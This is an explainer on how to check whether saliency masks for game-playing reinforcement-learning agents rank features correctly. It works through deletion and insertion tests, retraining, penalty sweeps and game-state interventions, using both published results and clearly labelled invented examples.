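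One frame is a small sample, but more frames from the same episode may add little, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If each episode contributes m frames and results from the same episode have correlation ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 10 episodes of 500 frames with ρ = 0.5, this is 5,000 / 250.5, or about 20. Taking a few frames from each of many episodes is better. Even then, every frame comes from one agent and one mask, so the result may not hold for others.

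### Removing and restoring features in order

A deletion test removes features cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each step. An insertion test starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. The usual score is the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

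The next table continues the invented example and gives the probability of moving left. The mask's order is ball, paddle, gap, score display, border. Ordering the features by removal effect swaps the gap and the score display.

| Objects removed or restored | Deletion, mask's order | Deletion, order by effect | Insertion, mask's order | Insertion, order by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
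| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Area under the curve | 0.294 | 0.290 | 0.542 | 0.588 |

The deletion test barely detects the mask's mistake, because by the third step the ball and the paddle are already gone from the input and the agent's probability of moving left can hardly fall further. The insertion test detects the mistake more clearly, because the score display has a large effect once the ball and the paddle are visible. Other agents could produce the opposite pattern, so it is worth running both tests and looking at the curves as well as the areas under them.

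Zuo and colleagues used both tests to evaluate VisionMask, which is closely related to SSINet. VisionMask also trains a network to mask frames for a frozen agent, but it produces a separate mask for each possible action. Its loss falls when the mask for the chosen action leads the agent to take that action, and when the masks for the other actions make it less likely. The loss also falls when the agent has no preference among actions after seeing only what the mask removed.

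They compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments, removing and restoring pixels rather than objects. The table gives VisionMask's areas and the best result among the other five methods, in percent.

| Environment | Deletion, VisionMask | Deletion, best other method | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 20.4 | 18.9 | 67.6 | 49.0 |
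| Enduro | 32.9 | 33.3 | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 6.4 | 7.6 | 34.3 | 30.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 17.0 | 18.8 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| VizDoom | 14.2 | 14.4 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Highway driving | 19.8 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

VisionMask had the best score in 11 of these 12 comparisons. The agent also chose its original action more often with VisionMask's masked frames than with any other method's, from 88 percent of the time in VizDoom to almost 100 percent in Seaquest. The two areas depend on which pixels go first, so they test order, while this third measure tests location.

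Some of the leads are tiny, and Zuo and colleagues give no error bars, so a difference of 0.2 could be noise. In Super Mario Bros., changing the replacement value moved VisionMask's deletion area from 16.8 with black to 25.0 with blur. That range of 8.2 points is far wider than its lead on deletion in any environment. But black had the worst insertion area, 51.7, compared with 67.5 for the game's background. A tester would therefore choose black based on deletion alone, but the background based on insertion alone.

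Only RISE, which scores pixels by covering random parts of the image and recording the output, beat VisionMask. RISE's heatmaps are almost uniform. In Super Mario Bros., their unevenness was 2 percent, compared with 82 percent for VisionMask, on a scale where 0 percent means all values are equal. Yet ranking pixels by those nearly equal values produced the better deletion score. A ranking can therefore be useful even when the differences between values are too small to see, which is another reason to test the order and the size of the values separately.

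Zuo and colleagues also removed individual objects. In a frame from Seaquest, VisionMask highlighted a shark and the oxygen bar. The agent stopped firing when the shark was removed, which confirms that the shark mattered. They did not report what happened when the oxygen bar was removed, so the test cannot rank the two objects.

### Frames the agent has never seen

Removing an object may produce a frame unlike anything the agent saw in training, in which case the agent's reaction may have little to do with the object. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a case of this in an image classifier. They removed small square patches from photographs, either at random or starting with the most salient regions, and accuracy fell faster with random patches. A tester comparing the two results would conclude that the saliency ranking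 was worse than a random one.

Balasubramanian and Feizi have a better explanation. Scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, and the classifier mistook the photographs for these. The most salient patches tend to lie next to each other, so removing them leaves a less misleading pattern. A fair random comparison should therefore remove regions of similar shape. For an agent, this means removing whole objects in random order instead of picking pixels at random.

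Removing more features can also move the output back towards its original value. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) describes a classifier that rated the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with 99 percent probability. Hiding the three most important words lowered this to 72 percent, but hiding more words raised it again, to 95 percent when only "words" was left. The ranking may have been correct, since hiding the top three words had the largest effect, but the later rise mostly reflects how the model treats nearly empty sentences.

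That treatment can differ between models that perform equally well. Crothers and colleagues hid words in order of importance until the prediction changed, and gave a higher score when fewer removals were enough. On a set of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic, two language models had almost the same accuracy score (90.3 and 90.7) but removal scores of 30.4 and 11.8. The second model's prediction never changed on 86 percent of the comments, compared with 9 percent for the first. About 91 percent of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues conclude that removal tests can compare explanations of the same model but should not be used to compare models. For agents, the equivalent is to compare several rankings for one agent on the same frames.

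The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with several replacement values, although each has drawbacks. Black or grey can shift the input far from the training data. Blur changes the input less, but the agent may still recognize and use the blurred object. A generative model can fill in a natural-looking background, but it may also restore the removed object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that an importance score is meaningful only relative to a reference value like these, so reports of the score should state which one was used. If replacing the score display with black had an effect of 0.25 but replacing it with grey background had an effect of only 0.01, the agent was probably reacting to the black rectangle.

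Balasubramanian and Feizi instead change how the network processes the frame. Their method, layer masking, passes a hard mask through the network with the image. Before each filter runs, the method fills a narrow band around the removed region with the average of neighbouring values, so the filter does not detect an artificial edge. Near the end of the network, it averages only the parts that remain. With layer masking, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, stayed above 70 percent accuracy with up to half of each image missing.

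Layer masking needs no retraining, so it is useful for an agent that is already trained. But it relies on the averaging step near the end of many image classifiers. Beylier and colleagues' Atari agents lack this step and connect every position in the last feature map to the next layer. The zeros from a removed region would still reach that layer, so the method would need some adaptation.

A more thorough remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) did this with language models in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. In half of each training batch they hid a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, and left the other half intact, so that missing words became a normal part of the model's input. They also checked the model's internal activations for signs that a masked text was unusual, which can detect a problem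 but cannot rule one out.

Their deletion test also updates the ranking after each step, because removing one word can make another more important. SSINet could do the same with little computation, since its decoder needs only one pass per frame. But the decoder was not trained on frames with missing objects, so its updated mask might be less reliable than the first one.

Madsen and colleagues can claim to explain the model people will use, as long as that is the model trained with missing words. Training a finished agent this way would produce a different agent. It might learn to fall back on the gap whenever the score display is missing, even if the original agent had no such backup. The approach therefore suits agents that have not been trained yet.

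### Training a new agent on what is left

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a test that retrains the model after every removal. The tester ranks the features of every training input, removes a top share, such as 10 percent, and trains a new model on what is left. The tester repeats this with larger shares and compares the new models with others trained after random removals. If the top-ranked features are informative, removing them should hurt performance more than removing random ones.

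The new models are trained on incomplete inputs, so a test input with missing features resembles their training data. But retraining tests whether a new model can perform well without the information in the removed feature, whereas removing the feature from a frozen agent's input tests whether that agent uses it.

These results can differ in either direction. Suppose the original agent tracks its progress using the score display and ignores the gap. A new agent trained on frames without the score display could learn to use the gap and play equally well. ROAR would then rate the score display as unimportant, although removing it changed the original agent's output by 0.25. Conversely, ROAR might rate the gap as important because new agents need it to learn good aim, even though the original agent never used it.

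Madsen and colleagues also point out that retraining takes a lot of compute, and that the pattern of removed features can reveal the correct answer, much as a mask's outline can. Another problem they list is that ROAR can't distinguish a poor ranking from a good one when the data has redundant features. They cite an earlier fix, which ranks the features again after each removal. Once the score display is gone and the new agent has switched to using the gap, the gap moves up the ranking and is removed next.

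Shi and colleagues also retrained agents, but kept the highlighted features instead of removing them. They trained new agents that could see only the pixels a given mask highlighted, and compared SSINet's masks with those of two older methods. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

| Game | SSINet | Perturbation method | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
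| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Agents trained with SSINet's masks did best in all three games, with returns 29 to 58 percent above those for the perturbation method. This is good evidence that SSINet's masks keep more of what an agent needs to learn the game. The evidence would be stronger if it included the returns of agents trained on full frames and the spread of the five runs. It would also be stronger if all the masks kept the same amount of the frame, because a mask that keeps more has an advantage. The new agents might also have learned to use hints in the shape of SSINet's masks, because the decoder works from the feature maps of an agent that already plays well.

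Even without these doubts, the comparison tests where the mask highlights, not how it ranks the highlighted features. Each new agent saw all of these features and could adapt to their brightness, so swapping the mask values of two features would probably not have changed its returns. Testing the order would require training a series of agents, where the first sees only the top object, the second sees the top two, and so on. A competing order would need a second series. With five objects and five training runs per step, each order would require 25 agents, and the results would still apply to the new agents instead of the original one.

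### What a good score has to beat

The probability of 0.04 in the five-object example compares the mask with random orders, which is a low standard. Ranking the objects from smallest to largest gives ball, gap, paddle, score display, border. This order uses no information about the agent, yet it reverses just two pairs, for a τ of 0.6. The mask reverses one pair, for a τ of 0.8. A ranking by brightness could also do well, since designers often make important objects bright. To support a claim about the agent, the mask should beat both rankings over many frames.

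Another control is to replace the agent's trained weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues applied this control to saliency maps in 2018. Crothers and colleagues note that a model with random weights can produce the same feature scores as a trained one. If a mask trained for an agent with random weights ranks the objects in the usual order, the order may come from the pictures rather than from anything the agent learned.

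This control needs care with a soft mask. An agent with random weights may produce almost the same output for every frame, so the penalty would dominate the loss and turn the whole mask black unless the tester lowered alpha. A large, bright object may also affect a random agent's output, in which case a mask that ranks it first is correct. The tester should measure removal effects for the random agent too and check whether the mask's ranking matches them. Crothers and colleagues report that untrained models get removal scores well above those for random masking, so beating a random ranking is not evidence that an agent has learned anything.

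A planted feature gives the tester a known answer to compare with the mask's ranking. In the invented game, someone could add a small square that is white when moving left is best and black when moving right is best, and train an agent with it. The tester would invert the square to confirm that the agent follows it, then check whether the mask ranks it first. This confirmation is needed because training does not always produce the intended dependence. Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to Pong that earned no reward, but their agents still gave it some attention and sometimes played it.

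A test with one planted feature can show only whether the mask finds it. Testing the order requires several features with known and different effects on the agent, and planting clues of different reliability may not be enough to produce them. Suppose three squares each indicate the best move independently and are right 95, 80 and 60 percent of the time. A perfect player would always follow the first, because the other two together are weaker evidence. If they were right 80, 75 and 70 percent of the time, a perfect player would follow the majority, and all three squares would count equally. The effects are easier to control in a hand-built driver. If its steering is 0.6 × a + 0.3 × b + 0.1 × c, where a, b and c are the brightness of three equally bright squares, the correct order is a, b, c. Madsen and colleagues warn that results from planted features depend on the model and the task, so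 a mask that passes such a test may still rank features wrongly for a real agent.

To check how much of the ranking is due to chance, the tester can train several masks for the same agent with different random seeds. If the gap and the score display swap ranks from one mask to the next, their order means little. But a stable ranking can still be wrong. When Zuo and colleagues measured how much each heatmap changed after small changes to the frame, RISE was the most stable method in all six environments. Its heatmaps are almost uniform, and a heatmap like that can easily be stable without ranking the features correctly.

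Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games, and calculated each object's share of the saliency over the same 50 inputs. They measured saliency mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an agent's output back through the network to the pixels. The shares were similar among agents trained with the same algorithm but clearly different between algorithms, even when the agents had similar scores. In Breakout, the bricks' share was about 60 percent for DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20 percent for A2C and PPO.

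The researchers then repeated the Breakout and Space Invaders analyses with three other saliency methods and five agents per algorithm. The main patterns held, including DQN and QR-DQN agents' strong preference for the bricks, but the amounts changed. One method made the bricks look more important to A2C and PPO agents than the others did. In a custom version of Pong, all three gave the agent's score display a larger share of the saliency than LRP did, so the ranking of objects within one agent could depend on the method.

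Such disagreement is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For the five-object frame, the same measure would be 0.9. Agreement between a soft mask and another heatmap is therefore unusual, but it is not necessarily useful evidence of importance, because both may favour large or bright objects.

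To connect the saliency with behaviour, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks in Breakout. At some stages of training, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward after the change, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above it, which together cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so they were not just reacting to any unfamiliar colour. Beylier and colleagues also found that DQN agents trained with a smaller memory of past experience had less saliency on the bricks and coped better with the new colours.

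This is good evidence for ranking agents by how much they depend on the bricks, but weaker evidence for ranking objects within one agent. For DQN and QR-DQN agents, the saliency ranking of the bricks and the score display matched the effects of changing them. But in A2C and PPO agents, the bricks had about a fifth of the saliency, and changing the bricks' colour barely reduced the agents' performance. These agents may still have needed to see that the bricks were there, which changing the colour does not test. Beylier and colleagues did not change the colour of the ball or the paddle, so the experiment cannot show whether either matters more than the bricks.

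## Testing the ranking by making the mask smaller step by step

Shi and colleagues could not verify their mask values, so they trained several masks for the same agent with larger and larger values of alpha, the weight of the penalty for keeping pixels. As alpha rises, the mask keeps less of the frame. If the least useful parts disappear first, the order in which features disappear is a ranking that does not rely on the shades of any single heatmap.

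### The lane lines in Duckietown

When Shi and colleagues ran this sweep on the lane-following agent, the bright area narrowed as alpha rose. The inner sides of the yellow dashed line and the white edge line stayed bright at higher alpha than the outer sides did, as did nearby stretches of line compared with distant ones. They concluded that the inner sides and the nearby stretches matter more to the agent.

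They presented this result as a series of heatmaps, without a rank statistic or a separate test of causal effect. A simple causal test would be to paint over the inner or the outer half of each line in the original frame and compare how much the steering changes.

Both findings are plausible for a car that steers by the nearest piece of road, but each has another possible explanation. The two sides of a painted line run parallel, so the outer side may have gone dark because an agent that can locate one side hardly needs the other. If the choice of side were random for each line, the inner side of both lines would remain one time in four. Distant lines are only a few pixels wide, and a decoder that smooths its mask dims narrow features more than wide ones, so distant lines might disappear early even if the agent uses them.

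Shi and colleagues also used masks with different alphas to study the agent's returns on four maps. The return had almost no relation to the share of the background that a mask removed (R² of 0.09 or less) and a moderate relation to the share of the lane lines that it covered (R² of 0.27 to 0.55). It was more closely related to the product of the two shares (R² of 0.50 to 0.76). These results connect a mask's location to how well the masked agent drives, but they don't test the order in which features disappeared.

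### The linear agent as alpha rises

For the linear agent with contributions of 4, 2 and 1, the best mask at an alpha of 0.5 was (1, 1, 0.5), which gives the two strongest features the same value. A sweep can show the difference between them. The next table lists the best mask as alpha rises.

| Alpha | Best mask | Output (7 without a mask) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 1, 0.5) | 6.5 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 6 |
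| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 6 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 5 |
| 6 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 12 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 20 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 28 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The weakest feature reaches 0 at an alpha of 1, the next at 6 and the strongest at 28. The features therefore disappear in order of their contributions, from weakest to strongest. Only one mask in the table, the one at an alpha of 4, shows the full order by itself, and a tester couldn't know in advance to pick it.

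The weakest feature has a mask value of 0.5 when alpha is 0.5, the second when alpha is 4, and the strongest when alpha is 20. A mask value therefore means very little unless the reader knows alpha, and the usual alpha for these masks is unclear. Shi and colleagues list 0.04 in their paper, but the example command in their code uses 0.02 for Duckietown.

When all contributions are positive, a feature reaches 0 once alpha equals its contribution multiplied by the sum of that contribution and all smaller ones. For this agent, that happens at 1 × 1 = 1, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 7 = 28. The gaps between these values exaggerate the differences between the contributions. If the contributions were 1, 2 and 2.2, the two strongest features would reach 0 at 6 and 11.4, so a feature that contributes a tenth more would need an alpha almost twice as large. For a linear agent, one could calculate the contributions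 from these values, but for a real agent the sweep can support at most a ranking of the features.

Another limit, visible in the output column, is that the output has already fallen from 7 to 4 by the time the mask starts to dim the strongest feature. This is harmless in a linear agent, where a feature contributes the same amount whatever else is visible. But a real agent may behave very differently when most of the frame is black, and the last feature left visible may simply be the one that still affects the agent when it can see almost nothing else.

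### Features the sweep misses or misplaces

A larger alpha doesn't correct the bias against large objects. In the earlier example, the ball had 4 pixels and contributed 2 in total, while the paddle had 40 pixels and contributed 4. With a penalty on every pixel, the paddle vanishes at an alpha of 0.4 and the ball at 3, although removing the paddle has twice the effect. Giving each object a single mask value and the same penalty corrects the order, so that the ball vanishes at 4 and the paddle at 24.

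The sweep also can't rank features whose contributions cancel. In the earlier example with contributions of 3, 2 and −2, the second and third features are gone before the sweep begins.

Trained networks can contain features that cancel each other's effects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements. They then removed growing sets of its internal features and counted how often its answer flipped between True and False. The count rose until they had removed about 96 features and then fell, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

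Redundancy causes a different error. For the agent that outputs the larger of two equal inputs, the mask drops one input immediately and keeps the other until alpha reaches 1. If training picks which input to keep at random, repeating the sweep with new random seeds would reveal the problem, because each input would be kept in some runs and dropped immediately in others.

### Different masks from different seeds

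Even without redundant features, masks trained separately can differ by chance. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, studied an older method that optimises a separate mask for each photograph. They found that its heatmaps changed with the random seed used to set the starting mask.

Two seeds can produce different heatmaps with nearly the same average score. In the same study, Bansal and colleagues found that the average insertion score varied 74 times as much when they changed the number of optimisation steps as when they changed the seed. The number of steps matters for a sweep too, because if some masks are still changing when training stops, part of the difference between the masks for two alphas comes from differences in how far training has progressed.

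Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, found even larger differences. For some photographs, different starting weights led to plausible masks that did not overlap. When they searched for several separate masks for one picture of a boat, parts of the boat, the water and the sky could each support the label "boat". A single sweep would follow only one of these explanations.

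SSINet may be more stable than these methods, because it trains one decoder on 50,000 frames instead of fitting a mask to each image. But Shi and colleagues do not report repeating their sweep with other seeds, so it is unclear how often the inner sides of the lines would rank highest.

### Fixing the area instead of alpha

The effect of alpha also depends on the scale of the agent's output. Measuring a steering angle in units half as large doubles every contribution, so 4, 2 and 1 become 8, 4 and 2. The features then vanish at alphas of 4, 24 and 112 instead of 1, 6 and 28. At an alpha of 5, the best mask changes from (1, 0.25, 0) to (1, 1, 0), although the agent drives exactly as before.

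Fong and colleagues avoid this problem with extremal perturbations. They choose the mask's area a, as a fraction of the image, and search for the mask m_a of that area that gives the highest output. They repeat this for several areas and report the smallest one that keeps the output at or above a chosen level Φ₀:

a* = min { a : Φ(m_a) ≥ Φ₀ },

where Φ(m_a) is the model's output on the masked image. For an agent, Φ could measure how closely the action matches the original one.

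To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and adds a large penalty to the loss if they differ from a target list. For a ten-pixel image and a target area of 30 percent, this list is seven zeros followed by three ones. The penalty's weight hardly affects the result as long as it is large enough to enforce the area.

The search no longer trades output against area, so doubling the agent's output or changing its units doesn't change which mask is best at a given size. For the linear agent, the best single feature contributes 4, the best pair 6 and all three 7. Someone still has to choose Φ₀, but the choice affects only where the search stops. A level of 5.5 requires two features, and a level of 6.5 requires three.

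Fong and colleagues used six mask areas, from 5 to 80 percent of the image, for most of their heatmaps and set Φ₀ to the model's score on the original image. To produce a heatmap with a single brightest point, they added up the masks for four smaller areas and blurred the result. A pixel's brightness then depends mainly on how many of the four masks kept it, which is close to ranking pixels by survival. They checked whether the brightest point lay on the right object, which tests where the top-ranked point falls but not the order of the other pixels.

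A sweep like this should be possible for agents. VisionMask, a masking method for agents by Zuo and colleagues, already has a target for the average mask value in its loss, and a tester could lower this target step by step. But a mask can average 0.3 by keeping 30 percent of the frame or by dimming all of it to 0.3, so the tester would also need something like the sorted list to get hard masks.

### When the best small set is not part of the best large one

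Fong and colleagues write that larger areas reveal more of the image "in order of decreasing importance". This assumes that each mask contains the next smaller one, but they train the mask for each area independently, and even perfect masks need not be nested.

Suppose another agent in the invented game outputs 3 if it sees the gap and 5 if it sees both the ball and the paddle, with or without the gap. It outputs 0 if it sees only the ball or only the paddle, because it has to compare their positions.

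| Objects kept | Best set | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap | 3 |
| 2 | Ball and paddle | 5 |
| 3 | Gap, ball and paddle | 5 |

When the mask shrinks from three objects to two, it drops the gap and keeps the ball and the paddle. When it shrinks to one, it keeps only the gap. Yet removing only the gap from the full frame doesn't change the output, while removing either the ball or the paddle lowers it from 5 to 3. If importance is measured by how necessary an object is to the output, the gap is the least important of the three.

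Ranking the gap first can still be right under another definition of importance. The gap has the highest average contribution, with a Shapley value of 2 compared with 1.5 each for the ball and the paddle. If the tester instead counts the sizes at which each object is kept, all three tie, because each appears in two of the three sets.

Raising alpha produces the same switch. With a hard mask and a penalty of alpha per object, the best set is the ball and the paddle when alpha is below 2, the gap alone when alpha is between 2 and 10.5, and the empty set when alpha is above 10.5.

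In 98.45 percent of the images that Fong and colleagues tested, the output never fell as the area grew towards a*. This is reassuring about the search, but it doesn't show that the masks are nested, because the outputs in the table never fall either.

Byra and Skibbe observed that separately computed masks can jump from one region to another as the area changes. To prevent this, they train one small network that maps a pixel's coordinates and the target area to a mask value. The same weights produce the masks for all areas, so the masks change more gradually. This probably removes many accidental jumps, but it could also hide a correct one, such as the jump in the example with the gap.

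*Extremal Contours*, the 2025 method that draws a smooth closed curve around a region, has a similar problem. The paper reports a sweep in which the target area grows from 10 to 70 percent of the image. Each curve encloses a single region, and every point in that region must be visible from its centre. A small curve therefore can't include both a ball and a distant score display unless it also covers part of the space between them. The curves' nested appearance, which suggests a ranking from the centre outwards, may come from the permitted shapes as much as from the model.

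As a control for the sweep, the researchers compare their curves with those for circles of random size and position, which shows whether the chosen regions preserve more of the model's response than arbitrary ones. They used image classifiers, but a tester could do the same for agents by comparing each mask with randomly placed regions of equal area.

### How to run the test

A tester can sweep either alpha or the area. The values should range from one where the mask keeps nearly everything to one where it keeps almost nothing. Doubling alpha at each step is sensible, because the linear agent's features vanished at values as far apart as 1, 6 and 28.

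Each value of alpha on the grid needs several seeds, so six values with five seeds each require 30 decoders. Shi and colleagues trained a decoder for 30 passes over 50,000 frames. At those settings, 30 decoders require 45 million frames of training. This is far less work than retraining agents, because the agent stays frozen and the recorded frames can be reused.

Starting each decoder from the one trained at the previous alpha saves time, but it can miss features that the best mask would include. When a mask value is close to 0, the sigmoid passes on very little gradient, so a feature that has been masked out may not return. Training each decoder from scratch avoids this problem. Running the sweep in both directions and comparing the results takes less compute and can show whether the problem occurs.

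For each object and seed, the tester then records the highest alpha at which the object's average mask value is still above a cut-off such as 0.5. The following results for the five-object frame are invented. The last column repeats the removal effects from the previous section.

| Object | Highest alpha survived, by seed | Median | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.16, 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
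| Paddle | 0.16, 0.16, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Score display | 0.08, 0.16, 0.08, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Gap in the wall | 0.04, 0.02, 0.16, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Border | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The medians put the objects in the same order as the removal effects, unlike the original mask, which ranked the gap above the score display. But the score display outlasted the gap in only four of five seeds. If each were equally likely to outlast the other, the score display would do so in at least four seeds with a probability of 6 in 32, or 0.19. More seeds would be needed to settle the order of that pair. The ball and the paddle tied in two seeds, and a finer grid might separate them.

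The highest alpha at which an object appears in the mask doesn't show whether the object disappeared at a lower alpha and came back, so the tester should look at the whole series for each seed. If the same object returns at the same point in most seeds, the best sets are probably not nested, and a single ranking can't describe them. If the returns vary between seeds, unstable training is the more likely cause. The tester should also record the agent's action at every step. Once the agent chooses its original action no more often than it would on a black frame, the order of the remaining features has little to do with its original behaviour.

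Comparing the mask with removal effects is useful even without a sweep. Tiwari and colleagues trained a soft mask over a language model's internal features to reproduce the output of a probe, a simple linear readout that detects whether a statement is true. Removing the 16 features with the highest mask values flipped 17.6 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6.1 percent for the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe. The mask selected more influential features, but removing all 16 at once doesn't test whether it ranked those 16 correctly.

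If the results of a full sweep disagree with the removal effects, the pattern of disagreement can help identify the cause. A feature that never survives but has a large removal effect may cancel out another feature's effect. A feature that survives until late in the sweep in some seeds, disappears early in others and has no removal effect probably has a substitute. Agreement between the two tests is weaker evidence if both replace features with black, since the agent may be reacting to the black areas in both.

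## Testing the ranking by changing the game or scene

In a simulator, the tester can avoid black patches and painted backgrounds by changing the game's own record of where things are, and the game then draws the new frame. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this for Atari games, whose source code is not public, by overwriting bytes in the console's memory while a game was running. Their collection of edits, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations across over 33 games.

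In the invented game, the tester can move the ball this way and get a properly drawn frame. The game can also continue from there, so the tester can measure the effect on later play as well as on the next move.

An edited game can still be odd, since it will just as readily draw a high score above an untouched wall.

### Three kinds of change

Atrey and colleagues sort changes by whether they affect the pixels, the game state, or the semantic concepts of interest. These concepts are the things a human viewer would name, such as "a gap in the wall".

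| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency methods use distortions, such as blurring a small region. "Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for a change that is meant to affect one thing but also affects others that matter.

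The last two labels depend on which concepts the tester has listed. Mirroring the wall preserves "there is a gap" but not "the gap is on the left". To test a ranking, the tester should change one feature and preserve every other feature on the list, which is hard. Filling the gap with bricks also increases the number of bricks. Moving the ball changes its distance from the paddle and from the gap. If the agent then moves differently, any of these changes could be the reason. The tester can sometimes compensate, for example by removing the same number of bricks elsewhere, but moving the ball always changes its distance from at least one other object.

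### Turning a heatmap into a claim that can fail

Only 3 of the 46 claims surveyed by Atrey and colleagues came with further experiments, and none of the 9 claims based on attention maps did. Five of those 9 came from Mott and colleagues, including the claim about tripwires in Space Invaders. Mott and colleagues did intervene in Seaquest by pasting in a fish, but the survey does not list this as a test of any of these claims.

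One of the three exceptions shows that a test can be simple. Object maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions in the maze, so the researchers added a pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent went past the pellet without eating it.

Other claims in the survey are so vague that no experiment could refute them. One states that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. To prevent this, Atrey and colleagues recommend a template:

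{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) makes a claim that is easy to turn into a prediction of this kind. In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the map suggested that just before a winning shot the agent attended to little except its own paddle, "not even the ball". If so, moving the ball slightly at that moment should not change the agent's next move.

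The claim that the ball matters more than the score display also fits the template. X is the observation that the ball has the higher mask value. R is a policy that depends more on the ball's position than on the score. B is the prediction that changing the ball's position alters the agent's move probabilities more than a comparable change to the score does. The claim fails if changing the score has an equal or larger average effect over many game states. The tester has to choose the states and the sizes of the changes before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could easily pick a pair of changes that agrees with the mask.

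One correctly ordered pair proves little, so the tester still needs to compare the full ranking with the measured effects.

### What happened in Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues tried their template in three case studies. Their agents, trained with the A2C algorithm, played Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can set the game state directly. They made gradient, perturbation and object maps of the same altered states. None of the maps was a trained soft mask or an attention map.

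The Breakout study tested a popular explanation that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. The tunnel was bright in the saliency map. If that meant the agent recognised tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed bright when the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways. But it became dimmer when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and the original pattern still did not return.

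The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was. But this study measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may have aimed at tunnels on one side, where it had usually dug them in training, and ignored them elsewhere. In that case the map would represent the agent accurately, and only the general explanation would be wrong. Checking this would require recording the agent's moves for each position of the wall.

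The study of the score display in Amidar did measure behaviour. It tested the hypothesis that the agent used the score to find its way around the board, and found that altering the score reduced the agent's reward but hardly affected the display's saliency. The table lists the four alterations. Its last column gives the correlation, for the object maps, between the changes in reward and saliency relative to the original game.

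| Change to the score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

The changes in reward typically came from agents dying early. Even the largest correlation, 0.274, would account for less than 8 percent of the variation in reward. For perturbation maps, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.02.

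The main text calls all but one of the four object-map correlations insignificant, but the appendix gives very small p-values for three of them. Those p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 consecutive steps as independent, so they probably overstate the evidence. After an agent died, the researchers also set the saliency to zero and carried the agent's last reward forward. Early deaths would lower both saliency and reward, which may partly explain these weak correlations.

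These results do not show whether the display mattered more or less than the player's figure, because the researchers made no comparable change to the figure.

The last study tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become brighter on saliency maps as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, object maps showed little relation between distance and saliency for most of the five enemies. The strongest reliable correlation was −0.275, for one enemy. (The table lists −0.298 for another, but its p-value fits −0.030, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

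The perturbation maps show more clearly why the intervention was necessary. In ordinary play, closer enemies were somewhat brighter for all five, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one correlation remained significant, at −0.126. Something else that changes during play, such as the player's position in the maze, may have affected both distance and brightness. As in Breakout, the study did not record whether the agent avoided nearby enemies, so it tests an explanation of the map and not the enemies' importance.

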